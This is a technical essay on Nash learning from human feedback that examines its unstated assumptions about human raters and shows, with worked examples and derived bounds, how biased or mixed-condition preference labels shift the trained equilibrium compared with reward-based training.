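# What Nash learning from human feedback assumes about its human raters

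## The preference game and where human judgement enters it

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a method for training a large language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting a chatbot to what people like. RLHF turns the judgements into a score for each response and trains the model to produce responses that score highly. NLHF replaces the score with a game between two versions of the model, in which a version wins when a person would prefer its response. It trains the model towards the equilibrium of that game, which is a way of responding that no other way of responding beats more than half the time.

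Mathematically, that guarantee concerns a table of probabilities, and people enter only as the source of those probabilities. How much the equilibrium reveals about anyone's preferences therefore depends on how the probabilities were produced. The method makes several assumptions about this, most of them unstated.

### From pairwise labels to a reward

Both methods start from pairwise labels. A developer shows a rater a prompt and two responses, and the rater says which response is better. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey work that treats training on human feedback as a kind of voting in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They say this approach is appealing because people can recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can specify it. Developers also often show a rater several responses, collect a ranking, and split it into pairs.

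RLHF then needs a rule for turning pairs into scores, and the common choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each response y a number r(y) and sets the probability that a person prefers y to y' at

P(y ≻ y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y')))).

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, as with the Elo ratings of chess players. This strongly restricts which preferences the scores can represent. If response B beats response A nine times in ten, and C beats A two times in three, then the predicted probability that B beats C must be 9/11, whatever raters would have answered. A developer fits the scores to the labels by maximum likelihood. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to raise the expected score of the language model's responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

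When raters disagree, fitting a single score settles the disagreement by a rule that nobody chose. Halpern and colleagues give the theorem that, with unlimited labels and complete freedom in the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability of beating a randomly drawn competitor. Voting theorists have long known that Borda's rule can pass over a majority's favourite. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate this with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Each cell below gives the share of the five who prefer the row's colour to the column's, with one half on the diagonal by convention.

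| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1 |
| Blue | 3/5 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Green | 0 | 2/5 | 1/2 |

Counting individual wins gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. A model trained on the reward outputs "red", although three of the five people ranked blue first.

Scores also rule out cycles, because if A outscores B and B outscores C, then A must outscore C. Yet a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each member is consistent, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. Munos and colleagues give an example with three raters, who rank the responses from best to worst as C, A, B; B, C, A; and A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

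### The preference game

Munos and colleagues replace the reward with a preference model, which takes a prompt x and two responses and returns P(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to y'. For a single prompt, these probabilities fill a preference matrix like the colour table. The framework requires only that the matrix be antisymmetric, meaning that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) sum to one. Any pattern of wins and losses that satisfies this is allowed, including cycles. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which proposes a sequential variant of the game, accordingly describes NLHF as making no structural assumptions about preferences. This is a fair description of the matrix's shape, but it leaves open how the numbers in the matrix are obtained.

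A policy, written π, is the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt. To compare two policies, one draws a response from each and averages the preference probability over many such draws, which gives P(π ≻ π'). The training objective is then

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π' of P(π ≻ π') ].

The goal is to find the policy whose worst result against any rival is the least bad. This can be treated as a game in which two players each choose a policy. One player receives P(π ≻ π') and the other receives one minus that amount, so the payoffs always add up to one. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees a solution when the set of responses is finite. Because the game is symmetric, its value is one half, so the solution π* wins at least half of comparisons, on average, against every other policy. When both players use π*, neither can gain by switching alone, so it is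 a Nash equilibrium.

In the colour table the equilibrium is to answer "blue" every time, because blue wins three fifths of comparisons against either alternative. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet winner. The three-rater cycle has no Condorcet winner, and its equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both situations by training copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model with two billion parameters, on 2,048 synthetic labels for each. The reward-trained copy settled on red in the five-person case and on one arbitrary colour in a cyclic case. The copy trained by self-play settled on blue in the five-person case and gave each colour a probability of roughly one third in the cyclic one.

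Kreweras described this solution in 1965, and Fishburn studied it in depth in 1984, as a voting rule called the maximal lottery. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) states that a maximal lottery is exactly a Nash equilibrium of the symmetric zero-sum game whose payoff is P − 1/2, the margin by which one response beats another. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) explains that it is a randomised version of the Condorcet winner and reduces to the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Plain NLHF is therefore an election held separately for each prompt, with every possible response as a candidate and the raters as the electorate.

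What developers train in practice is a modified game. They add a penalty of strength τ for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π', μ).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Munos and colleagues include the penalty because a learned preference model is probably more accurate on responses like those it was trained on, and because the reference policy may be one that the developer already knows to be safe. The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique, where ties in the matrix can otherwise leave several. When one compares two candidate solutions, the preference terms cancel by antisymmetry, and the remaining penalty terms allow only one solution. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies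 this equilibrium with the quantal response equilibrium, which economists devised in the 1990s for players who choose better options more often but don't always choose the best.

The regularised equilibrium π* has a weaker guarantee than the plain one, a point that descriptions of NLHF tend to omit. Rearranging the definition shows that π* beats a rival π' with probability at least 1/2 + τ·(KL(π*, μ) − KL(π', μ)). This bound is at least 1/2 when the rival is the reference policy μ, but it falls below 1/2 when the rival diverges from μ more than π* does. With τ = 0.008, which Munos and colleagues chose for their summarisation experiments, a rival whose divergence from μ exceeds that of π* by 10 could win up to 58% of the time.

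### How Nash-MD finds the equilibrium

The algorithm in the original paper, Nash-MD, takes its name from mirror descent, a standard optimisation technique. At step t it forms an opponent, mₜ, by blending the current policy with the reference policy: it takes a weighted average of their log-probabilities, with weight ηₜτ on the reference, and rescales. It then computes how often each response would beat a response drawn from this opponent, and shifts probability towards the responses that do well:

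πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) · exp(ηₜ · P(y ≻ mₜ)).

Here ηₜ is the step size. The blend distinguishes the method from plain self-play, in which the policy plays only against its current version. Self-play can circle around an equilibrium without settling, as when two rock-paper-scissors players keep choosing whatever beats the other's last move. Older remedies make the average of all past policies converge, so a developer would have to store many copies of a very large model. With Nash-MD, the latest policy converges without averaging.

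Munos and colleagues prove that each update multiplies the KL distance to the regularised equilibrium by at most 1 − ηₜτ and adds at most 2ηₜ². With step sizes ηₜ = 2/(τ(t+2)), the distance after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). This bound is loose at realistic settings. For τ = 0.008, it falls to 1 only after about 125,000 updates. The theorem covers only an idealised algorithm that stores a separate probability for every response and uses exact values of P(y ≻ mₜ), not the version for language models, which takes gradient steps on sampled responses.

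The family also includes Nash-EMA, whose opponent is a running average of past parameters; self-play preference optimisation, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues used for their colours; an online form of identity preference optimisation; and the optimistic multiplicative-weights method. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved that this last method converges to the unregularised equilibrium when one exists that gives every response positive probability. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) lists several more methods. They all search differently but take the pairwise preference as the payoff, so any flaw in the payoff table affects all of them.

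### Raters are the payoffs

Both players in this game are policies. Raters choose no strategy and receive no payoff. Munos and colleagues define the preference probability as the chance that a person Z, drawn from a distribution ν over people, prefers y to y' given x. A rater only sees two responses and says which one they prefer, and the average of such answers is one cell of the table.

The same holds when people judge responses during training. The paper describes a variant with no preference model, in which a person judges each pair of responses as soon as the policy generates it, and the update uses that answer, one or zero, in place of the probability. The person may see the model's style change from week to week, but the mathematics still treats each answer as a noisy sample of a preference probability that was fixed beforehand.

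The worst case in the max-min objective covers every rival policy, but the preference table is fixed by the raters' answers. If raters misreport, or would answer differently on another day, the equilibrium is still unbeatable on the table their answers produced. A game theorist who thought raters cared about the trained model would treat them as players with their own strategies and a stake in the outcome, which NLHF does not do.

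### What the preference probability leaves out

Munos and colleagues state the central premise in passing, while arguing that a reward model depends on which responses were in its training data and a preference model essentially does not. They write that the preference probability is "just a function of x, y, y'". They were making a narrow point about sampling, but taken literally, the expression excludes the many other inputs to a human judgement. It describes real raters only if four conditions hold.

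P(y ≻ y') can be a single number only if the conditions of judgement do not change the odds that a rater prefers y to y'. These conditions include the instructions, the order of the responses, and how many pairs the rater has just judged. The setting in which someone will use the answer must not change the odds either. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that a reply that suits a comedy show may be out of place at work, and that the prompt alone may not reveal which setting the rater has in mind.

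A rater's choice between two responses must also not depend on the other responses on the screen. This matters when raters rank several responses at once. If a rater orders four responses and the developer extracts six pairs, each label must be the same as if the rater had seen only that pair.

The probabilities must also stay the same for as long as developers collect and use labels, a property called stationarity. Munos and colleagues say an advantage of NLHF is that developers can keep the preference model between rounds of training and enrich it with new data. Pooling old and new labels makes sense only if both come from the same underlying probabilities. Maura-Rivero and colleagues list changes in social values as an open problem and suggest methods that keep updating.

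Finally, answers must be sincere. Raters who prefer one response must select it, instead of choosing whichever one they expect to push the model in a direction they like. A label records which response the rater selected, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues distinguish selecting a response from preferring it. They show that the two lead to the same maximal lottery if indifferent raters choose at random, which they consider reasonable once the developer shuffles the order of the responses. Their result deals with indifferent raters, so sincerity remains a separate assumption about raters who have a preference.

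A fifth assumption is that the population of raters, ν, is given and does not change. The probability P is an average over these raters, so it depends on who they are, even though ν is not among its arguments. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) shows this dependence by building its matrix from three simulated groups of annotators, each with a fixed weight. One group likes long analytical text, one likes brevity and one likes balance. Changing the weights changes the matrix even though no individual has changed their mind, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds that maximal lotteries are sensitive to such shifts.

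Reward-based training also relies on all five assumptions, since it starts from the same labels, and it adds the Bradley-Terry formula. NLHF removes the formula but keeps the five assumptions about raters, which are easy to overlook once the formula is gone. NLHF is not a theory of how people judge, and it would be unfair to fault it for lacking one.

### Which results depend on which assumptions

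The existence of an equilibrium depends on almost none of this. An antisymmetric matrix is enough, and a developer can guarantee antisymmetry by making raters choose one of the two responses, showing each pair in both orders equally often, and averaging the results. The two entries for a pair then sum to one even if every rater always picks the response shown first. In that extreme case the labels carry no information and every entry is one half, so every policy is an equilibrium of the unregularised game and the regularised equilibrium is the reference policy.

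The convergence proof for Nash-MD also requires the preference matrix to stay the same at every update, because it tracks the distance from each successive policy to one fixed equilibrium. If entries change during training, the equilibrium moves, and the proof's recursion has no term for that movement. The step sizes also shrink, so a late change in the raters' answers would affect the policy very slowly. By the thousandth update, each step closes only about 0.2 per cent of the remaining gap. If people answer during training, convergence therefore requires their preferences to stay the same and the population of raters to stay fixed. If the developer instead fits a preference model first and then freezes it, the matrix is constant by construction, and the algorithm moves toward its equilibrium whether or not the matrix still matches people's preferences.

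The result can be described as a policy that people prefer only if all five assumptions hold. Each entry must be the probability that someone from the intended population, judging that pair on its merits, would sincerely choose one response over the other, and that probability must remain correct when the model goes into use. The colour experiments of Maura-Rivero and colleagues met these conditions because a program simulated the raters. It picked a person from a fixed population, looked up that person's unchanging ranking of the colours, and recorded the answer. The results are therefore good evidence about the aggregation rule but provide none about human raters.

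## How a changed comparison moves the equilibrium

A rater's bias enters NLHF as an error in the preference matrix, and its effect on the trained model is often counterintuitive. A bias that makes raters more likely to pick a response can make the model give that response less often. An error of two percentage points may change nothing, or it may reduce a response's share of the model's answers from nearly half to zero. Examples with two or three responses show why.

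### Three responses in a cycle

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Write a, b and c for the three margins, so that P(A ≻ B) = 1/2 + a, P(B ≻ C) = 1/2 + b and P(C ≻ A) = 1/2 + c. Without the penalty for leaving the reference policy, the equilibrium must use all three responses. A policy limited to two of them would do best to put everything on the stronger one, and it would then lose to the third. Each response must also win exactly half the time against the policy as a whole, because otherwise the policy could gain by using the better ones more. With pA, pB and pC for the three shares, this means

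a·pB = c·pC,  b·pC = a·pA,  c·pA = b·pB,

and therefore

pA : pB : pC = b : c : a.

Each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the table below, P(B ≻ C) and P(C ≻ A) stay at 0.60 and only P(A ≻ B) changes.

| P(A ≻ B) | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.429 |
| 0.60 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.55 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
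| 0.51 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a bias raises A's win rate over B from 0.60 to 0.65, C's share of the equilibrium rises, although nobody has judged C any differently. At the old shares, A would now win more than half the time, because it beats B more often. A larger share of C, which beats A, is needed to cancel that advantage.

A's share rises down the table as raters prefer A to B less often, until it reaches nearly one half. When P(A ≻ B) falls below 0.5, A's share jumps to zero. At 0.48, B beats both A and C, so B is a Condorcet winner and takes all the weight. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of A and B that gives A at most half of the weight is an equilibrium.

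Jumps of this kind occur only at ties. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), a study of maximal lotteries, shows that the equilibrium is unique for almost every set of preferences and varies continuously wherever it is unique. The preference matrix is very unlikely to land exactly on a tie, but it could plausibly land close enough for a small bias to push it across one, particularly when the model's candidate responses are similar in quality. Halpern and colleagues also report that adding a near-duplicate of a response can disturb a maximal lottery, however close the copy, although adding an exact duplicate does not. Raters are almost evenly split between near-copies, so very small differences decide which copy the model uses.

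Changing one cell at a time is artificial, since most biases would affect every comparison involving a response. Suppose raters like A's formatting, and this adds δ to its chance of winning against both B and C. Then a grows by δ and c shrinks by δ. The sum of the margins stays the same, and so does A's share, b/(a + b + c). With all margins at 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the shares become 1/3 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/2 for C. A's share stays at 1/3 while δ is below 0.10. Once δ exceeds 0.10, A beats both rivals and becomes the model's only answer.

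### What the learned policy can lose

These shifts look alarming, but they cost the policy surprisingly little when one counts only wins and losses. The bound that follows is derived here and not taken from a paper. Let P be the true preference matrix and P̂ the one the developer has, and suppose that no entry of P̂ is wrong by more than ε. Let π̂ be the unregularised equilibrium of P̂. By definition, P̂(π̂ ≻ π') is at least 1/2 for every rival π'. The true probability P(π̂ ≻ π') is an average of the same comparisons with the correct entries, and an average cannot be off by more than its worst term. So

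P(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 − ε for every rival π'.

In the cycle, suppose the true value of P(A ≻ B) is 0.60 and the developer's labels put it at 0.65. The policy that does best against the learned policy then always answers B, and the learned policy wins 48.6% of the time against it. The bound allows a win rate as low as 45%. If the labels instead put P(A ≻ B) at 0.48, the learned policy always answers B and wins 40% of comparisons against A, while the bound allows as little as 38%. The bound cannot be improved in general. With only two responses, if A truly wins with probability 1/2 + ε and the error pushes the learned value just below 1/2, the learned policy always answers B and wins 1/2 − ε of the time against A.

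By the same argument, the loss against a rival that always gives response y' equals the error in the comparisons between y' and the learned policy's responses, weighted by how often the policy gives each one. Errors in comparisons between two responses that the policy never gives don't affect this loss. If a Condorcet winner beats every rival by a margin larger than ε, it still wins every comparison in the developer's matrix, so the errors don't move the equilibrium.

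So a developer who evaluates the model by its win rate may hardly notice that the matrix is wrong. In the example with the value 0.48, the true equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, while the learned policy always answers B. That is a large difference for a user who wanted A or C, but in a head-to-head test the learned policy still wins 40% of the time against the worst possible opponent. The regularised equilibrium has a weaker guarantee to begin with, and the error lowers it by the same ε.

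### What the penalty does to the movement

The penalty of strength τ removes the jumps, and it limits how far the policy itself can move. The author or authors of *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* point out that the equilibrium without a penalty need not change smoothly with the preferences. With the penalty it does, for a reason visible in the equation that defines it:

log π(y) = log μ(y) + P(y ≻ π)/τ + constant.

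A response's log-probability under the equilibrium policy is the sum of its log-probability under the reference policy μ, 1/τ times its win rate against the equilibrium policy, and a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

A second bound, also derived here, follows from this equation. Let π be the regularised equilibrium of the true matrix P, and let π̂ now be that of the developer's matrix P̂, with the same μ and τ. Let d(y) = π̂(y) − π(y) be the change in each response's probability, and let D be the sum of the absolute changes, which is the L1 distance between the two policies. D ranges from 0, when the policies are identical, to 2, when they have no response in common.

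Write the equation once for each policy, subtract, multiply by d(y) and sum over all responses. The left side becomes KL(π̂, π) + KL(π, π̂). The constants drop out because the changes d(y) sum to zero. The right side splits into two parts, each divided by τ:

- Σ d(y)·[P(y ≻ π̂) − P(y ≻ π)], the effect of facing a different opponent. This equals Σ d(y)·d(y')·P(y ≻ y') over all pairs, which is zero by antisymmetry.
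- Σ d(y)·[P̂(y ≻ π̂) − P(y ≻ π̂)], the effect of the wrong entries. Each bracket is at most ε in size, so the sum is at most ε·D.

The two KL terms therefore add up to at most ε·D/τ. By Pinsker's inequality, each KL term is at least D²/2, so together they are at least D². Hence D² ≤ ε·D/τ, and

D ≤ ε/τ.

This proof depends on antisymmetry. In most games, a change in one player's behaviour provokes a change in the other's, and these reactions can compound. Here, antisymmetry makes the terms that describe the reactions cancel, so only the original error remains. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* contains a bound of the same form for a broader class of games with risk-averse players. This bound on the KL divergence between the two equilibria grows with the square of the error and falls with the square of a constant, which is τ for ordinary NLHF.

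The bound is useful only if ε is small compared with τ. Since D can never exceed 2, an error of 1.6 percentage points already makes the bound empty at τ = 0.008, the setting of Munos and colleagues. One can see how the policy actually behaves from the case of two responses. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and raters prefer A with probability p, the defining equation reduces to

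π(A)/π(B) = exp((p − 1/2)/τ).

| p = P(A ≻ B) | Share of A, τ = 0.1 | Share of A, τ = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.475 | 0.223 |
| 0.51 | 0.525 | 0.777 |
| 0.55 | 0.622 | 0.998 |
| 0.60 | 0.731 | over 0.999 |

With the weaker penalty, a bias that raises raters' preference for A from 49% to 51% raises the model's rate of giving A from about a fifth to more than three quarters. The actual change near p = 1/2 is about half the bound, so the bound is not very loose. When the reference policy is not uniform, the equilibrium odds of A are the reference odds multiplied by the same exponential. At τ = 0.008 and p = 0.55 the multiplier is about 518, so A would be the usual answer even if the reference policy gave B a hundred times as often as A.

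The cycle still behaves oddly under a weak penalty. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.008, raising P(A ≻ B) from 0.60 to 0.65 changes the shares from one third each to about 0.296 for A, 0.277 for B and 0.427 for C, so A's share falls even though raters now like it more. Linearising the defining equation shows that, for small changes around the even cycle, A gains from its own improvement only if τ is greater than a third of the common margin, which is about 0.033 here. Lowering P(A ≻ B) to 0.48 gives B about 92% of the weight and A nearly all the rest. A stronger penalty would protect the policy better against errors in the matrix, but it would also make the policy respond less to raters' real preferences.

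### Labels from mixed conditions

Labels for the same pair often come from different conditions, such as two versions of the instructions or two times of day. Suppose a share w of the labels for every pair comes from a condition with matrix P₁, and the rest from one with matrix P₂. As labels accumulate, the observed frequencies approach wP₁ + (1 − w)P₂. Training then leads to the equilibrium of this average matrix, which is generally not the average of the two equilibria.

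Suppose raters compare two responses, A and B, under two conditions with equal numbers of labels, and training applies no penalty. Raters prefer A 70% of the time in the first condition and 40% in the second, so the equilibrium is "always A" in the first and "always B" in the second. A model trained on all the labels always answers A, because A wins 55% of the comparisons overall. Averaging the two equilibria would instead give each response half the time.

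A third response can make the difference larger. In the first condition below, A is the Condorcet winner. In the second, B is.

| | First condition | Second condition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A ≻ B) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| P(C ≻ A) | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| P(C ≻ B) | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.675 |

The model trained on the pooled labels always answers C, which neither condition alone would have produced. This may be a sensible compromise if the conditions stand for two groups of people, since C is a close second for both. But if one condition is a faulty screen layout, the fault makes the model give a response that raters under the good layout would reject in favour of A.

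If two conditions give the same equilibrium, pooling their labels preserves it. Brandl and colleagues call this property population-consistency, meaning that if two electorates would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when combined. It holds because a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy under both P₁ and P₂ also does so under any average of them. The same is true of the regularised equilibrium if μ and τ are the same. Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only voting rule that combines this property with a strong form of indifference to duplicates, given some basic conditions such as continuity. Averaging is therefore part of what defines the method, and a developer who wants to undo it must record which condition each label came from.

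### Nash and reward-based training under the same errors

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution is less sensitive than the reward solution to the make-up of the rater population. Their example has three responses and three types of people. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. Each type is split evenly on the other two pairs. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − s of the population, and types 2 and 3 make up 1/3 + s/2 each.

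For s between −1/3 and 1/3, the Nash equilibrium gives y₁ and y₂ a share of 1/3 + s/2 each and y₃ a share of 1/3 − s. These shares change smoothly as s passes through zero, but the reward solution without a penalty always answers y₁ when s is slightly positive and y₂ when s is slightly negative.

The cycle formula explains both this result and the seemingly contradictory jump in the first table. The margins in the example are 1/6 − s/2 for y₂ over y₁, and 1/6 + s/4 for each of the other two wins. Putting them into the formula reproduces the shares that Munos and colleagues report. No margin changes sign for s between −1/3 and 1/3, and only the first reaches zero, at s = 1/3, when type 1 has disappeared from the population. The example therefore stays inside a cycle, where the equilibrium changes smoothly. It also starts from a three-way tie in Borda scores, where the reward solution is most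 unstable. The example shows that the Nash solution can be more stable than the reward solution, but not that it is in general.

The example of five people and three colours from the account of the preference game is a fairer test because each method has a clear winner, blue for the unregularised Nash solution and red for the reward solution. Suppose the true P(blue ≻ red) is 0.60 and only this comparison is learned wrongly. The Nash solution changes if the learned value falls below 0.50, and the reward solution changes if it rises above 0.70, so each is 0.10 away from switching, in opposite directions.

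If all three comparisons can be wrong at once, it takes larger errors to change the Nash solution than the reward solution. Errors of just over 0.05, each in the most harmful direction, change the reward solution by lifting blue above red in Borda score. The Nash solution stays at blue until an error reaches 0.10, because it depends only on whether blue still beats each rival. The comparison between red and green therefore doesn't affect the Nash solution, though it helps to decide the reward solution.

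The reward solution can also change with the mix of sampled responses, even if every entry is correct. In the colour example, when red and blue are equally common, the reward solution is red if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses and blue if it makes up less. The Nash solution is blue in either case, as long as the developer has enough labels to estimate every pair.

The two methods also differ in which errors they amplify. With two responses, the odds in the penalized reward solution depend on the score difference, log(p/(1 − p)). An error that moves p from 0.50 to 0.51 changes this difference by 0.04, while one that moves p from 0.98 to 0.99 changes it by 0.70. In the Nash solution, both errors change the exponent by 0.01/τ. Reward training is therefore much more sensitive to mistakes in nearly unanimous comparisons, such as a few careless answers on pairs that almost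 everyone judges alike. On nearly even comparisons, the two methods react the same way once the penalty strengths are adjusted to match.

On balance, the Nash solution is more robust to how the developer samples pairs and to errors about lopsided comparisons, but it has no general advantage when an error reverses the majority preference.

### The welfare guarantee and the raters it assumes

A policy that wins more comparisons may not make people better off, because a label does not record how much the rater cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this gap in *Distortion of AI Alignment* by giving each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and comparing policies by average utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best available policy's average utility to that of the policy the method learns, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

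They prove that the distortion of NLHF, with unlimited labels, is at most

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

β describes how reliably people choose the response with the higher utility. Suppose someone comparing their favourite possible response with their least favourite picks the least favourite 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.6 and the distortion is at most 2.34, so the learned policy delivers at least 43% of the best achievable average utility.

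The proof uses the fact that the learned policy, being an equilibrium, wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility. If a person has utilities u and v for two responses, the probability that they choose the first is at most 1/2 + β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ is a constant that depends on β. This bound is linear in u and v, so averaging it over people and responses shows that a quarter of the learned policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the best policy's. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the learned policy's, which is the formula above.

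The worst-case guarantee weakens as β grows, which means it is weaker for more reliable raters. Someone who always picks the better response gives the same label however much they care about the difference. Occasional errors reveal the size of the difference because they become less frequent as it grows. Gölz and colleagues also show that no method can do better from one comparison per person. In their construction, a small minority cares intensely about one response while everyone else slightly prefers the others, and the group sizes make every comparison split evenly, so the labels can't identify the response with the highest average utility.

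Without a limit on distance from the reference policy, reward-based training has a distortion of at least about β for large β, roughly twice that of NLHF. With a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in β. This happens in an example with three responses, one of which dominates the training comparisons but is almost absent from the reference policy. The reward model fits that response well but ranks the other two wrongly, and the limit then forces the policy to choose between those two. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of reward-based training is unbounded. The bound for NLHF holds in all of these cases. For the regularised game, it compares the learned policy with policies that are no further from the reference than the learned policy is.

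Actual losses may be well below the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and measured welfare on held-out ratings. In the group that each method served worst, distortion averaged 1.28 for NLHF and 1.08 for their own method, which can give different groups different answers. The guarantee of Gölz and colleagues applies only to the average over the whole population, not to any particular group.

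All of this assumes that each rater has a fixed utility for each response and chooses between two responses by the Bradley-Terry formula applied to those utilities, with the same β for everyone. It also assumes that raters are drawn independently from the population whose welfare counts. One rater's answers may be correlated, so the model allows for someone who ranks all the responses once and then answers consistently. It does not let choices depend on screen position, the other responses on display, or a wish to steer the outcome. NLHF itself does not assume the Bradley-Terry formula for the population as a whole, but its welfare guarantee assumes it for each member.

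Part of the guarantee can survive if raters follow this model and some bias then shifts the matrix. Brodkey and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee for policies that a rival can beat by a limited margin. Combined with the first bound above, their result implies that errors of at most ε in the preference probabilities lower the guaranteed average utility by up to 4ε/β. With β = 4.6 and errors of five percentage points, the reduction is up to about 0.043. If the best policy would give people an average utility of 0.8, the guaranteed level falls from 0.34 to 0.30, which raises the distortion bound from 2.34 to about 2.7. If the best policy would give only 0.1, the guaranteed level is 0.043 without errors, and the errors remove all of it. Collecting more labels reduces the part of ε that comes from sampling, but not the part that comes from a bias all the raters share.

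## Judgements that depend on wording, order and earlier answers

NLHF allows raters to answer the same question differently on different occasions. A rater who picks A over B 60% of the time affects the preference matrix in the same way as a group split 60 to 40. But that 60% must not depend on the order of the responses, the wording of the question or the rater's earlier answers.

Psychologists have long doubted that preferences are this stable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice.

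### The order of the two responses

When people compare AI responses, order seems to matter much less than it did for stockings. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the two responses swapped, and human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. If appearing first adds δ to a response's chance of winning, swapping the order changes that chance by 2δ. This can't exceed the share of verdicts that changed, so δ averages less than five percentage points, and less still if some verdicts changed for other reasons. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) analysed randomly ordered comparisons in which people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, although raters with opposite biases could have cancelled each other out.

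A constant bonus δ for the first response would do little harm, even uncorrected. Suppose the developer records each label in the row of the response that appeared first. The two entries for a pair then sum to 1 + 2δ instead of 1, so the matrix is no longer antisymmetric. The equilibrium does not change, because adding the same amount to every payoff does not affect which response does best against a given opponent. In the Nash-MD update, the bonus multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, and rescaling removes it.

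This works only if the bonus also applies when a response is compared with itself, as it would if raters saw two copies of the same response. If the developer sets those comparisons to one half by convention, the equilibrium can change. With P(A ≻ B) = 0.55 and a bonus of 0.10, the first player would answer A a quarter of the time and the second player three quarters of the time, although both players always answer A in the correct equilibrium.

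Randomising the order avoids the problem. The plug-in in *Copilot Arena* (2025) asks programmers to vote between two code completions, one above the other, and randomises which one goes on top. If each response comes first half the time, its probability of being chosen rises by δ in half of its comparisons and falls by δ in the rest, so the average is the true probability.

A fixed bonus can't be quite right, though, because it could push a probability of 0.97 above 1. The alternative is to add the effect of order to the log-odds, which *DIAL* (2026) traces to Davidson and Beaver's 1977 work on the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows a bias of 1 on the log-odds scale.

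| True P(A ≻ B) | A shown first | A shown second | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.739 | 0.277 | 0.508 |
| 0.60 | 0.803 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| 0.90 | 0.961 | 0.768 | 0.864 |

This bias moves A's chance of winning by 45 points in the middle row, far more than the human evidence suggests. Even so, balancing the order never reverses the majority. If the true log-odds x are positive, then x + 1 is greater than 1 − x, so A wins more often when it comes first than B does when B comes first. A's average win rate therefore stays above one half. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the same compression towards 0.5 in an experiment where model judges saw every pair in both orders.

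A Condorcet winner therefore remains one. If every margin shrank in the same proportion, the unregularised equilibrium would stay the same, and the regularised one would change as if the developer had chosen a larger τ. Shrinking 0.60 to 0.579, for example, is like raising τ from 0.008 to about 0.010. But narrow margins shrink more than wide ones, by about 21% in the first two rows against 9% in the last. In a cycle where A beats B with probability 0.90, and B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.60, this uneven shrinkage raises C's share of the unregularised equilibrium from 0.67 to 0.70. A developer who has recorded the order can remove this error by averaging the log-odds for the two orders instead of pooling the labels, which gives exactly 0.60 in the middle row.

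The guarantee about majorities assumes that the same curve describes every rater. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A, but half of those 60 click on the first response without reading. If each response appears first equally often, A gets 45 votes and B gets 55. Careless raters can reverse the result when their preferences differ from everyone else's, but otherwise they only shrink the margin.

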